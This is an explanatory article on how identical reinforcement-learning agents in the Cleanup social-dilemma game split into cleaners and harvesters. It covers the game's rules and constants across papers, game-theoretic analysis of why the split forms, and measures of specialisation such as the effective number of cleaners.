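# Role specialisation between cleaners and harvesters in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and its stability across random seeds

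## The Cleanup game and what counts as a role

Cleanup is a simple grid-based video game, usually played by computer programs. Players earn points by eating apples, but the apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning earns no points. When the programs learn the game by trial and error, some groups end up with a few members that do nearly all the cleaning and others that do nearly all the eating, although nobody assigned the jobs. Role specialisation means a lasting difference between agents in how they divide their effort between tasks.

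### Independent learners and social dilemmas

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the reward it can expect over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one world, and each agent's actions affect what the others observe and the rewards they receive.

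Most of the agents discussed here are independent learners. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* that each such agent has its own neural network and its own stream of experience, and shares no parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) with the others. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of the environment, like the river, but their behaviour keeps changing as they learn.

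The alternative to giving each agent a separate network is parameter sharing, where one network controls every agent. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer both options in *SocialJax*, a suite of fast social-dilemma games. They note that separate networks train more slowly but keep agents from converging on uniform conventions. Agents that share a network can still act differently within an episode because they are in different places and see different things. But unless the network also receives each agent's label as an input, no agent can have a lasting habit that the others lack. The main training curves in *SocialJax* come from the shared version.

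Cleanup belongs to a family of games that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced. In a sequential social dilemma self-interest and group interest pull apart, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperating is a long course of behaviour and not a single choice. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to N players. Sort the policies into cooperating and defecting ones, and let R_c(l) and R_d(l) be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when l players cooperate. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

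- Everyone cooperating pays more than everyone defecting: R_c(N) > R_d(0).
- Everyone cooperating pays more than being a cooperator whom defectors exploit. The paper writes R_c(N) > R_c(0), but with no cooperators there is no payoff to average, so it presumably means a lone cooperator.
- Defecting pays more than cooperating, R_d(i) > R_c(i), when few agents cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

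The problem in Cleanup is greed, because once enough agents clean, the next one earns more by staying in the orchard. Guo and colleagues measured payoffs at each number of cooperators in their own version of the game and found that apples need at least three cleaners to grow.

### The rules and constants

The 2018 game has five agents, an apple field and a separate river. Each agent sees a 15 × 15 window of the map and can move, turn or fire one of two beams. The cleaning beam removes waste. The other beam takes 50 points from the agent it hits and 1 point from the agent that fires it. Apples are the only source of reward, at 1 point each, so agents earn nothing for cleaning. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) used the same game on a 25 × 18 grid with episodes of 1,000 steps.

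Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40% of the river. At that point, no more waste appears and no apples grow. Every episode starts in this saturated state, so no agent can earn anything until one of them cleans. If each event dirties one tile, as in *SocialJax*, the group must remove an average of one tile every two steps to hold the waste level steady, or about 500 tiles an episode. This quota is the same for five agents as for ten and at any waste level below saturation, although agents take longer to reach waste when it is sparse.

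The apple-growth rule needs care, because the 2018 paper prints it in a form that contradicts its own description. The appendix gives the chance of an apple appearing as 0.125x, where x is the "saturation" of the river. Read x as the share of the river under waste, and apples grow fastest when the river is dirtiest. The main text has it the other way round, with waste lowering the growth rate linearly until growth stops. *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020), which uses the same five-player game, also has growth falling as waste rises. The 2025 paper by Hughes and colleagues gives a usable equation:

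P = P_max × (H − F) / (H − L)

Here F is the share of the river that is polluted now, H is the share at which growth stops, and L is the share below which growth is at its maximum, P_max. Code should set P to zero when F exceeds H. The *Clean Up* documentation for meltingpot-pz, a port of the seven-player version in the Melting Pot benchmark, lists the defaults as P_max = 0.05, H = 0.4 and L = 0. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) describes the same line in words, with a 5% chance of growth at each orchard location when the river is clean, falling to 0% at 40% waste.

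With those numbers the equation becomes P = 0.05 × (1 − F/0.4), which multiplies out to 0.125 × (0.4 − F), where 0.125 is the constant from 2018. So the printed formula is correct if x stands for how far the river is below saturation, which is probably the intended meaning.

*SocialJax* has a similar problem. Its formula is correct when the depletion threshold is 0.4 and the restoration threshold is 0, but the accompanying text describes the depletion threshold as the lower bound of the pollution range and the restoration threshold as the upper bound. Anyone who chooses constants from that description will get a game in which apples grow faster as pollution rises.

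The constants also vary between papers that all call the game Cleanup or Clean Up:

| Version | Agents | Waste level at which growth stops | Maximum growth chance | River at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, 2018 | 5 | 40% | 0.05, on the reading above | saturated |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2025 (artificial agents) | 5 | 32% | 0.03 | saturated in training, clean in tests |
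| meltingpot-pz | 7 | 40% | 0.05 | waste already on the map, new waste only after step 50 |

The starting state determines whether a group can eat before anyone has cleaned. Guo and colleagues describe a river that stays uncontaminated for the first 50 steps, which would let everyone collect some apples without cleaning. Yet their selfish agents earn an average of zero in this game, which seems inconsistent with a clean river. Their games derive mainly from Melting Pot, so the river probably behaves as the port's documentation describes, with only new waste delayed until step 50.

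Some versions also change the rewards. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), each shot of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, so an agent that only cleans finishes with a negative total reward instead of the zero it would get under the 2018 rules.

### One episode as a cleaner, a harvester or both

In the 2025 version, the agents start at random places in the middle of the map. A cleaner walks to the river, turns towards a patch of waste, fires, then moves along the bank and fires again. A pure cleaner does this for the whole episode and, under the 2018 rules, earns nothing. A harvester walks the other way into an empty orchard, earns nothing until the cleaners have brought the waste below saturation, and then collects apples as they appear.

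The cleaning beam has a short range, so an agent that both cleans and harvests has to leave the orchard to clean, and it spends some steps of every trip doing neither. meltingpot-pz nonetheless describes alternating between the two as the productive way to play. In that version, each agent observes how many others cleaned on the current step, which helps the group avoid all cleaning at once while ripe apples go unpicked.

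*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports a sharp split among seven agents, which were small language models with separately trained add-ons and no role labels. Three agents stayed in the orchard rows and ate about 57 to 60 apples each. Three others stayed on the river shore and ate none, and the seventh hardly moved. An idle agent can eat as few apples as a pure cleaner, so apple counts alone are not enough to identify a role.

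A role also has to last. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode, so each agent's group kept changing. In populations where every agent had the same social preference (a term added to its objective that depends on how the other agents are doing), they describe some agents that keep doing the prosocial work however much their group changes. They consider this a training failure because the policy does not adapt to the group. It is also a clear case of a role, because the behaviour stays with the agent from one group to the next.

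Researchers can also assign roles by giving agents different rewards. In *Should I tear down this wall?*, one policy received an extra +1 for each unit of waste it cleaned and another received −1, and the resulting groups collected close to the optimal number of apples. A split into roles is harder to explain when all the agents learn from the same reward rule.

### Free-riding in a group that does well

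A harvester benefits from the clean river without helping to clean it, which is free-riding even when the group as a whole prospers. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* gives the best joint strategy for six agents as four pickers and two cleaners. The group's total reward is therefore highest when four agents free-ride on the other two, who receive no reward if they only clean and cleaning itself earns none.

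Groups with nearly the same total reward can divide it very differently. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model wrote the agents' policies as ordinary programs. A program tuned for the group's total reward left the worst-off agent on −182, with equality at 0.55 on a scale where 1 means that every agent earns the same. A program tuned for the worst-off agent rotated the roles every 50 steps so that every agent took a turn cleaning. The worst-off agent then earned 296 and equality rose to 0.98, with almost no loss in total reward.

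Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, found an even more lopsided case in a mixed group of five language models, where a single cooperative agent kept the apples growing for everyone but reduced its own return by doing so.

### Random seeds and the three questions

Trial-and-error learning uses random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called the random seed. In a training run, the seed typically fixes the initial network weights, the actions that agents sample while exploring, and the chance events of the game, such as where waste appears. The example code in *SocialJax* starts from one seed, 259, and splits it into separate streams for the environment and for each agent's actions. A greenhouse-control codebase listed on ecosyste.ms instead takes one seed for the environment and another for the model and its training. With two seeds, an experimenter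 can hold the game's chance events constant and vary only the learners, or do the reverse.

When a paper reports results over several seeds, the seeds may vary something other than training. In *OpenSocialJax*, each of the three seeds selects a map and a set of hidden rules for language models that do not learn from reward, so the spread between seeds reflects different games. A seed also may not fully determine a run. The 2018 agents learned from 24 copies of each agent that played in parallel and sent updates asynchronously, so the order of updates can depend on machine timing.

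At the start of a standard run, the agents have the same network design, learning algorithm, available actions and reward rule. They differ only by chance, in their initial weights, the first actions they sample and their starting positions. If the game draws new starting positions for every episode, no agent always starts by the river. Some studies add other differences. Hughes and colleagues in 2025 gave their agents a concern for reputation by penalising them for cleaning less than the group average and, much less heavily, for cleaning more. They drew the strengths of both penalties at random for each agent.

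The agent index is the fixed label (agent 1, agent 2 and so on) that an agent keeps throughout a run. It should not affect the game, but in some implementations it can. One open-source version of Cleanup resolved the agents' cleaning beams in index order, so the same two shots from the same two places could clean different tiles if the agents swapped labels. Indices can also be mismatched between versions, because the Melting Pot port numbers its players from 0 to 6, while the original starts at 1.

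Three questions about a set of training runs are easily confused: whether the agents split into cleaners and harvesters, how specialised they become, and which agent takes which role.

Agents often don't develop a useful split between cleaning and harvesting. The selfish populations that McKee and colleagues trained had an average collective return of −9.9 in Cleanup, which means they failed to keep the apples growing. When a split does form, the degree of specialisation can vary. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) trained two-agent groups with ten seeds per method, and under one baseline method most agents settled into a split where one cleaned most of the waste and the other ate almost all the apples. These agents were highly specialised, but each may still have done a little of the other's job.

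Role assignment, meaning which index ends up in which role, can change between runs while the form and depth of the split stay the same. Suppose that two of five agents clean, as Hughes and colleagues observed in 2018 for one kind of agent. There are ten possible pairs of cleaners, and the rules give none of them an advantage, so ten runs could produce equally deep splits with a different pair each time. If the two cleaners always share the work equally, averaging each index's share of the cleaning over those ten runs gives every index one fifth, the same as in a group with no roles.

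## Why identical learners take different roles

Agents that start alike settle into lasting roles only if small accidental differences between them grow. Whether they grow depends first on how much reward an agent gets from cleaning and from harvesting, given what the others do. Researchers can often work out these payoffs before training any agents.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices between two options where each person's payoff also depends on what others choose. A Schelling diagram plots one agent's payoff against x, the number of other agents that cooperate. The curve C(x) shows what the agent earns by cooperating, and D(x) shows what it earns by defecting. In the notation above, C(x) is R_c(x + 1) and D(x) is R_d(x).

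*Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) gives the example of a six-player game in which every agent either always paddles or always flails. If three of the other five paddle, the sixth agent earns more by paddling (about 800) than by flailing (about 490).

A split needs a particular shape. These invented payoffs for a group of five have it:

| Other cooperators (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
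|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating, C(x) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Payoff for defecting, D(x) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

When two of five agents cooperate, each cooperator has one cooperating co-player, so it earns 3 and would earn 2 by switching. Each of the three defectors has two cooperating co-players, so it earns 6 and would earn 4 by switching. No agent gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. In general, let C(j) and D(j) be the payoffs for cooperating and defecting with j cooperating co-players. Then k cooperators (with at least one agent on each side) form an equilibrium when C(k − 1) ≥ D(k − 1) and D(k) ≥ C(k).

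A mix of cooperators and defectors is stable where the cooperators' curve on the plot drops from above the defectors' curve to below it. If the cooperators' curve instead rises from below to above, the stable outcomes are everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. Game theorists call this case a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. If the defectors' curve is higher throughout, everyone defects.

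The same analysis works for any pair of policies. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) compared agents that fired a beam to remove rivals from a shared orchard with agents that did not. Late in training, firing gave a higher return at every mix of the two policies, so the equilibrium was for every agent to fire. However, the average return was highest when seven agents did not fire.

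### Drawing the diagram for Cleanup

A gridworld has no payoff table, so the experimenter has to estimate one by taking a cooperating policy and a defecting policy, running every mix of the two and recording the average rewards. Hand-written scripts for a cleaner and a harvester are enough for a first check, which in a five-agent game requires six mixes and no training, but the results hold only for those scripts. The experimenter also has to choose a threshold between cooperating and defecting, because cooperativeness in such games is a matter of degree, as Leibo and colleagues point out.

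Hughes and colleagues trained the policies for their 2018 diagram in a modified game. They removed some agents' ability to clean, which forced those agents to free-ride, and gave the others a small reward for the group's success so that they would clean. A replication's diagram should count only the apples each agent eats, because including the bonus would make cooperation look more rewarding than it is.

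In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues took cooperators from a group trained on a common reward and defectors from a group trained on individual rewards, then averaged the results over 30 episodes. They found that apples need at least three cooperators, so the reward curves for cooperators and defectors both start flat at zero. If defecting earns more reward than cooperating once three others clean, this version has two kinds of equilibrium, one with three cooperators and one with none. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the smallest group that makes cooperation worthwhile the minimum viable coalition, and notes that a larger one generally takes more coordination to reach.

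Other versions of the game have no such dead zone. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues told language models to care either about the whole group or only about their own score. A lone cooperator among defectors earned more than a defector in a group with no cooperators, so fear gave no reason to defect, though greed did. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also found greed without fear in a four-agent version.

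The cooperators in these diagrams can also eat apples, so the curves compare agents that do some cleaning with agents that do little or none, rather than pure cleaners with pure harvesters.

### Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Two small games show what greed does with and without fear. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used these payoffs for gridworld versions of both:

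| Own choice | Chicken: other cooperates | Chicken: other defects | Prisoner's Dilemma: other cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns more by defecting whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two selfish learners therefore both end up defecting, regardless of random differences in training.

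In Chicken, each agent does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. An agent facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while an agent facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each, one agent defects and gets 5 while the other cooperates and gets 2. The rules don't determine which agent takes which role, so Madhushani and colleagues class Chicken as an equilibrium selection problem.

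### How a small difference grows

Let one agent cooperate with probability p and the other with probability q. The first agent earns 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q on average by cooperating and 5q by defecting, so cooperating is better by

(2 + q) − 5q = 2 − 4q.

This is positive when the other agent cooperates less than half the time and negative when it cooperates more. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same sum gives −1 − q, which is always negative.)

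Replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory, turn this advantage into a learning rule. The probability of an option rises when it pays better than the agent's average and falls when it pays worse. For two separate learners:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 4q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2 − 4p)

Both rates are zero at p = q = ½, where each agent cooperates half the time and neither has a reason to change. To see what happens nearby, write p = ½ + u and q = ½ + v, with u and v small. Since p(1 − p) is then about ¼, the equations reduce to du/dt = −v and dv/dt = −u. Adding and subtracting them gives

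d(u + v)/dt = −(u + v)

d(u − v)/dt = +(u − v)

The factors −1 and +1 are the eigenvalues of the system at the equal point. If both agents cooperate too much or too little, they return towards that point. But if one cooperates slightly more than the other, the gap between them grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. A gap of 0.02 therefore reaches 0.2 after about 2.3 units.

The growth ends at one of two corners, (p = 1, q = 0) or (p = 0, q = 1), where one agent cooperates and the other defects. Deviations near these corners shrink at rate 2, while deviations near the corners where both cooperate or both defect grow at rate 2. The line p = q separates the two outcomes, so the agent that starts out slightly more cooperative becomes the cooperator. It then earns 2, less than the 2.5 that each agent earned at the equal point, while the pair's total rises from 5 to 7.

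Larger groups behave in the same way if the advantage of cooperating falls as more of the others cooperate. Near a point where all N learners cooperate equally, the direction of change in which they all raise or lower their cooperation together is stable. The other N − 1 directions, in which some agents cooperate more and others less while the total stays the same, are unstable. Five learners can therefore settle on the total cooperation the group needs while their individual contributions diverge.

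The result also depends on the learners being separate. Suppose a single number x describes a whole population in which individuals meet at random:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 4x)

The equilibrium at one half is now stable. In biology, this describes a population of fixed types in which cooperators and defectors coexist because the rarer type earns more. The same result in machine learning describes a single network that controls both agents and learns to have each one cooperate or defect with equal probability.

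### From the equations to deep networks

A policy-gradient learner adjusts its network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. If the policy has two actions and one parameter that sets the odds between them, the equal point in Chicken has eigenvalues of +¼ and −¼. The positive eigenvalue means that a small difference between the learners grows, so they still split into different roles, but more slowly.

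Many such learners also receive an entropy bonus for keeping their behaviour random, which makes a split between roles less likely. Adding a bonus of strength h to the replicator equations changes the eigenvalues to 1 − h and −1 − h, so a gap between the agents grows only if h is below 1. Madhushani and colleagues used a bonus of 0.003. They rescaled rewards during training, so their figure is not in the same units as h, but a bonus that small probably does little to prevent roles from forming.

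A bigger problem is that the derivation starts near the equal point, where both agents already know how to cooperate. An untrained Cleanup agent moves at random and seldom cleans effectively, so a group starts close to the corner where everyone defects. Agents leave that corner quickly in Chicken because a lone cooperator earns more, but in a version of Cleanup that needs three cleaners, a lone cleaner earns nothing from cleaning.

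The payoffs also change as agents become more skilled. In the diagram Perolat and colleagues drew after 500 training episodes, each additional agent that did not fire lowered everyone's returns. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were not firing, each additional one raised returns for the agents that fired and lowered them for the rest. A diagram based on fully trained policies may therefore misrepresent the incentives agents faced while their roles were forming.

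If the game rewards doing the opposite of the others, the equations therefore give good reason to expect that separate deep learners can split into different roles, and that chance will determine which agent takes which role. They don't show whether learners will reach the region where the split begins, or how long that will take.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The volunteer's dilemma is the closest game to Chicken with more than two players. One contributor is enough for everybody, but each player would prefer that someone else contribute. The usual example is a snowdrift blocking a road. In the gridworld snowdrift game of *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024), an agent's best policy was to clear snow if nobody else did and to free-ride if somebody did.

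*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest* includes a similar game with four agents. Removing a snowdrift gives every agent 6 points, but the remover loses 4. If the game is reduced to one drift and one simultaneous decision, a volunteer nets 2 points and the others get 6. If nobody acts, everyone gets 0.

Suppose all four agents volunteer with the same probability, and let w be the probability that an agent waits. They are indifferent between volunteering and waiting when 2 = 6(1 − w³), which gives w ≈ 0.87. Each agent then volunteers about 13% of the time, and 58% of the time nobody clears the drift. If one agent specialised in volunteering, the drift would be cleared every time. That agent would still earn 2, the same as it expects when all four randomise, while the other three would earn 6 instead of 2.

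The volunteer gets a share of what it provides, but a pure cleaner in Cleanup does not. Madhushani and colleagues also used *Externality Mushrooms*, a five-player game with Chicken-like incentives in which the provider does get a share. When an agent eats a green mushroom, the reward is split equally among all players, including that agent.

### Why selfish reward does not hold a pure cleaner in place

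Payoffs can be scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, with S as the payoff for cooperating alone. When free-riding on a cooperator yields more than 1, the game is Chicken if S is above 0 and a Prisoner's Dilemma if S is below 0. An agent that only cleans eats no apples, so its S is 0, on the border between the two games. If every shot of the cleaning beam loses the agent a point, as in the version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, S is negative.

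The Chicken payoffs show the effect on learning if "cooperate" now means cleaning all the time. The cooperator earns 0 whatever the other agent does, and a defector still earns 5 against a cooperator, so the advantage of cooperating becomes 0 − 5q = −5q. At the split, where one agent cleans and the other harvests, a harvester that strays returns to harvesting at rate 5. The corresponding rate for the cleaner is 0, because it earns 0 against a harvester whether or not it cleans.

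That tie assumes that apples stop growing as soon as the cleaner stops cleaning. In Cleanup, the river takes time to fill with waste, and ripe apples remain in the orchard, so an agent that only cleans can raise its reward by walking over and eating one. If other agents also clean, it may be able to stay in the orchard. An agent that is rewarded only for the apples it eats but cleans for the whole episode is therefore not playing its best response, and its behaviour needs another explanation.

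### Part-time cleaning

The simplest explanation is that most cleaners also eat. Suppose an agent spends 80% of its time cleaning and the rest eating. If it stopped cleaning, the river would become too polluted for apples to grow, and the agent would soon eat nothing. Its payoff for cooperating alone is now above 0, so the pair is back in a game of Chicken, where the unequal outcome is stable. The same is true if cleaning takes 95% of its time. A very lopsided split can therefore be stable among selfish agents, as long as the cleaner eats some apples and no other agent would take over its work.

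This fits the measured diagrams, in which the cooperators could eat. Another game also provides evidence that selfish agents will do part of a shared job. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 24 agents that could replant berries in different colours. Berries ripened faster the more of them shared a colour, so replanting helped everyone, including the planter. Agents planted until about 58% of the berries had the same colour and then left further planting to others, although more planting would have benefited everyone.

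Köster and colleagues thought specialisation played a relatively small part in that game. Agents that can profit from their own contributions may keep contributing without dividing into roles. Part-time cleaning also cannot explain agents that eat nothing, such as the three in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* that stayed on the river shore.

### Social preferences and payment

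A pure cleaner can have a reason to stay if its objective includes other agents' rewards. Let an apple eaten by another agent be worth a fraction r of an apple it eats itself. Suppose that by leaving the river it would eat a apples, and the group's total would fall by L. It does better to stay when

r > a / (a + L).

If an agent would gain 50 apples by leaving and the group would lose 150, r has to exceed one quarter. Madhushani and colleagues set such preferences with an angle, weighting an agent's own reward by the cosine and the average reward of its co-players by the sine. In a group of five, r = ¼ corresponds to 45 degrees.

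In 2018, Hughes and colleagues used a different preference, advantageous inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning more reward than the others. They describe it as a simple model of guilt. A pure cleaner never earns more than the others, so it incurs no penalty. The penalty it would incur as a harvester discourages it from switching roles.

Even at the strength that worked best, 0.05, the penalty for eating an apple can exceed the 1 point the apple is worth. The penalty depends on a running total of recent rewards that fades by a fixed factor f at each step, so a single apple keeps reducing the agent's reward for some time. If the agent's co-players have eaten nothing, and ignoring the discounting of future rewards, the penalties from one apple add up to 0.05/(1 − f), which is more than the apple's value if f is above 0.95. The total is lower when only some of the others are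 behind.

Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt reduces the short-term payoff of defecting by more as the number of cooperators rises, until cooperating has the higher payoff. This payoff structure, a Stag Hunt, can sustain cleaning once several agents do it, but it doesn't explain why only some of them clean. That is probably because a few agents can remove enough waste from the river for everyone. The timing of the guilt penalty also matters, because its benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed it.

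Gifts of reward from other agents can lead an agent to clean without changing what it values. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest*, agents learned to give part of their rewards to co-players whose actions had helped them. In the run the paper shows in detail, one of four agents did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game, but it received the most gifts. In a second experiment, one gift-giving agent played with three ordinary selfish learners, and one of the selfish learners took up cleaning. A group of only selfish learners earned almost nothing. When an agent trained to maximise the group's reward replaced the gift-giver, it did all the cleaning itself and received nothing.

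### Learning that stalls

An agent may also keep cleaning because it has stopped learning. In actor-critic methods, which Hughes and colleagues and many others use, the size of an update depends on the gap between the reward an agent receives and the reward it predicted. If an agent earns 0 at the river and has learned to expect 0, there is no gap, whatever it does there. Its rewards then won't change its behaviour unless it happens to wander into a productive orchard. It might have reached this state by both cleaning and eating early in training, then finding the orchard empty once faster harvesters had learned to eat everything in it.

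Groups can also get stuck at the other extreme, where nobody cleans. Suppose each of five agents independently tries cleaning 10% of the time. At least one is cleaning about 41% of the time, but at least three are cleaning only about 0.9% of the time. If apples need three cleaners, the agents will rarely get the benefit that is supposed to teach them to clean.

Further training can test whether a cleaner has stalled in its role. The experimenter freezes the other agents and keeps training the cleaner with more random exploration, rewarding it only for the apples it collects itself. If it moves to the orchard and earns more, its role was not a best response. If it still spends most of its time cleaning, the role is at least stable against the alternatives it tried. Madhushani and colleagues have already trained selfish agents against frozen partners, though for a different purpose.

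### Getting better with practice

Agents that start with equal skills can develop different ones during training. An agent that happens to clean more sees more of the river, so its network gets more training in finding waste and aiming the beam. The agents that benefit from the cleaner river get more practice at harvesting. Each agent then has a stronger reason to keep its role.

A small model shows when this is enough to cause a split. Let two agents put efforts x and y into cleaning. Each agent's payoff is a benefit B(x + y) from the total effort minus a cost K that depends on its own effort, and each adjusts its effort to raise its own payoff. Near the point where both do the same amount, a difference between them grows at the rate −K″, where K″ is the change in marginal cost as effort increases. The agents drift apart if K″ is negative, which means that each extra unit of cleaning adds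 less cost than the last. Total effort still settles if K″ is above 2B″, where B″ is the change in marginal benefit as total effort increases, and is negative because the benefit levels off.

Both practice and distance can make K″ negative. A skilled cleaner removes more waste in the same time, and an agent already at the river can clean a second tile without walking there again. Graded effort like this can also split a single evolving population into high and low contributors, which biologists call evolutionary branching. Branching requires a larger saving, with K″ below B″ and not just below zero.

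*OpenSocialJax* provides some evidence that more skilled agents clean more. Its language-model agents had to discover which combinations of tools removed which waste. Agents that knew two or three combinations cleaned about 15.6 cells per 100 steps of tool-making and cleaning, compared with 9.3 for those that knew one. These agents kept notes and did not retrain their networks, so the comparison supports the link between skill and output more than it supports the whole feedback loop.

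Whether an early lead lasts can depend on the map. Perolat and colleagues let twelve agents learn on maps with walled orchards, where an agent could guard an entrance and keep the others out. The first to learn this took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up on a map with four equal orchards, but never did on a map where one orchard was richer than the rest.

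## How to measure role specialisation

Researchers measure role specialisation by who does the cleaning, by how differently the agents behave, or by who gets the apples. Two groups can score similarly on one measure and very differently on another, so it helps to compute all three on the same data.

The invented counts below describe one episode in three groups of five agents. Each group removes 500 tiles of waste and eats 800 apples worth 1 point each, so the groups differ only in which agents do what.

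| Agent | Split group | Sharing group | One-cleaner group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 tiles, 10 apples | 100 tiles, 160 apples | 500 tiles, 0 apples |
| 2 | 230 tiles, 30 apples | 100 tiles, 160 apples | 0 tiles, 200 apples |
| 3 | 20 tiles, 240 apples | 100 tiles, 160 apples | 0 tiles, 200 apples |
| 4 | 0 tiles, 260 apples | 100 tiles, 160 apples | 0 tiles, 200 apples |
| 5 | 0 tiles, 260 apples | 100 tiles, 160 apples | 0 tiles, 200 apples |

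### Shares of the cleaning

Let p_i be the number of tiles that agent i removes. The group's total cleaning is P = p_1 + … + p_N, which Hughes and colleagues used in 2018 to measure contribution to the public good. Agent i's cleaning share is s_i = p_i / P. In the split group, the shares are 0.50, 0.46, 0.04, 0 and 0.

The effective number of cleaners reduces the shares to one figure:

N_eff = 1 / (s_1² + s_2² + … + s_N²)

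For the split group, this is 1 / (0.2500 + 0.2116 + 0.0016) = 2.16. If k agents clean equally and the rest don't clean, the result is k, so the measure runs from 1 to N. The sharing group has 5 effective cleaners and the one-cleaner group has 1. Ecologists use the same formula to count species, and economists use it to count competitors in a market. Guo and colleagues applied it to cleaning in *OpenSocialJax*.

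Calculating an agent's cleaning share requires only a log of which agent removed each tile. A log of cleaning shots is a poor substitute, because shots that miss would count as work. Tile counts can still miss useful work. In *OpenSocialJax*, agents have to lighten dark waste twice before anyone can clear it, and only the agent that clears the tile gets credit. An agent that spends the episode lightening waste for others therefore has a cleaning share of zero.

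Different divisions of the cleaning can give the same effective number. If one agent does 65.9% of the cleaning and the other four split the rest equally, the result is again 2.16, even though this group has one main cleaner, not two. Listing the shares from largest to smallest shows which division occurred.

The effective number also does not measure how much cleaning gets done. A failing group that removes only three tiles in a whole episode, two by one agent and one by another, has 1.8 effective cleaners, which looks like a role split. If no agent removes any tiles, the shares are undefined. Guo and colleagues also report total cleaning, because a falling effective number can mean either division of labour or free-riding.

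*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports the share of cleaning done by the two agents with the lowest returns, a and b. This share, s_a + s_b, ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 2/N when all N agents clean equally, or 0.40 for five agents. It is 0.96 in the split group and 1.00 in the one-cleaner group.

This measure needs rewards as well as tile counts, and it shows whether the agents that clean also earn little reward. It doesn't show whether there are one or two cleaners, and it leaves out a third. It also tends to exceed 0.40 over short periods even when there are no roles, because an agent that happens to clean more has less time to eat.

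### Comparing how agents spend their effort

An agent's cleaning share doesn't measure what it does with the rest of its time. Suppose two agents remove 250 tiles each and the other three remove none, but each of the five eats 160 apples. This group has two effective cleaners, and so does a group in which two agents only clean. To tell the two groups apart, the experimenter has to compare the agents' effort profiles, which are the fractions of its effort that each agent puts into each task.

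The usual tools come from information theory and start with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. If an agent puts a fraction p of its effort into cleaning and the rest into eating, the entropy of its profile in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 0 for an agent that does only one task and 1 for an agent that divides its effort evenly.

#### Jensen-Shannon divergence

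The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the entropy of the group's average profile minus the average entropy of the agents' own profiles:

JSD = H(average profile) − average of H(profile of agent i)

*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to pairs of agents in Overcooked, a game in which players cook and deliver soup. For two agents, the measure ranges from 0, when both divide their effort in the same way, to 1, when they have no activity in common.

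For the split group, the divergence can be calculated by counting each tile removed and each apple eaten as one act, which gives every agent 260 acts. Cleaning makes up 38% of all acts, so the average profile has an entropy of 0.96 bits. The agents' own entropies are 0.24, 0.52, 0.39, 0 and 0 bits, which average 0.23. The divergence is the difference between 0.96 and 0.23, or 0.73 bits.

The highest possible value depends on the number of agents and tasks. Mieczkowski and colleagues write that 1 means completely separate activities for any number of agents, but with base-2 logarithms that is true only for two agents. Five agents doing five different tasks would score log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32. Five agents with only two tasks can score at most 0.97, when two only clean and three only harvest, or the reverse.

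*MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn a series of Overcooked tasks, instead averages the divergence over all pairs of agents. This average never exceeds 1, but with five agents and two tasks its maximum is 0.6, because some pairs must share a role. The split group scores 0.46.

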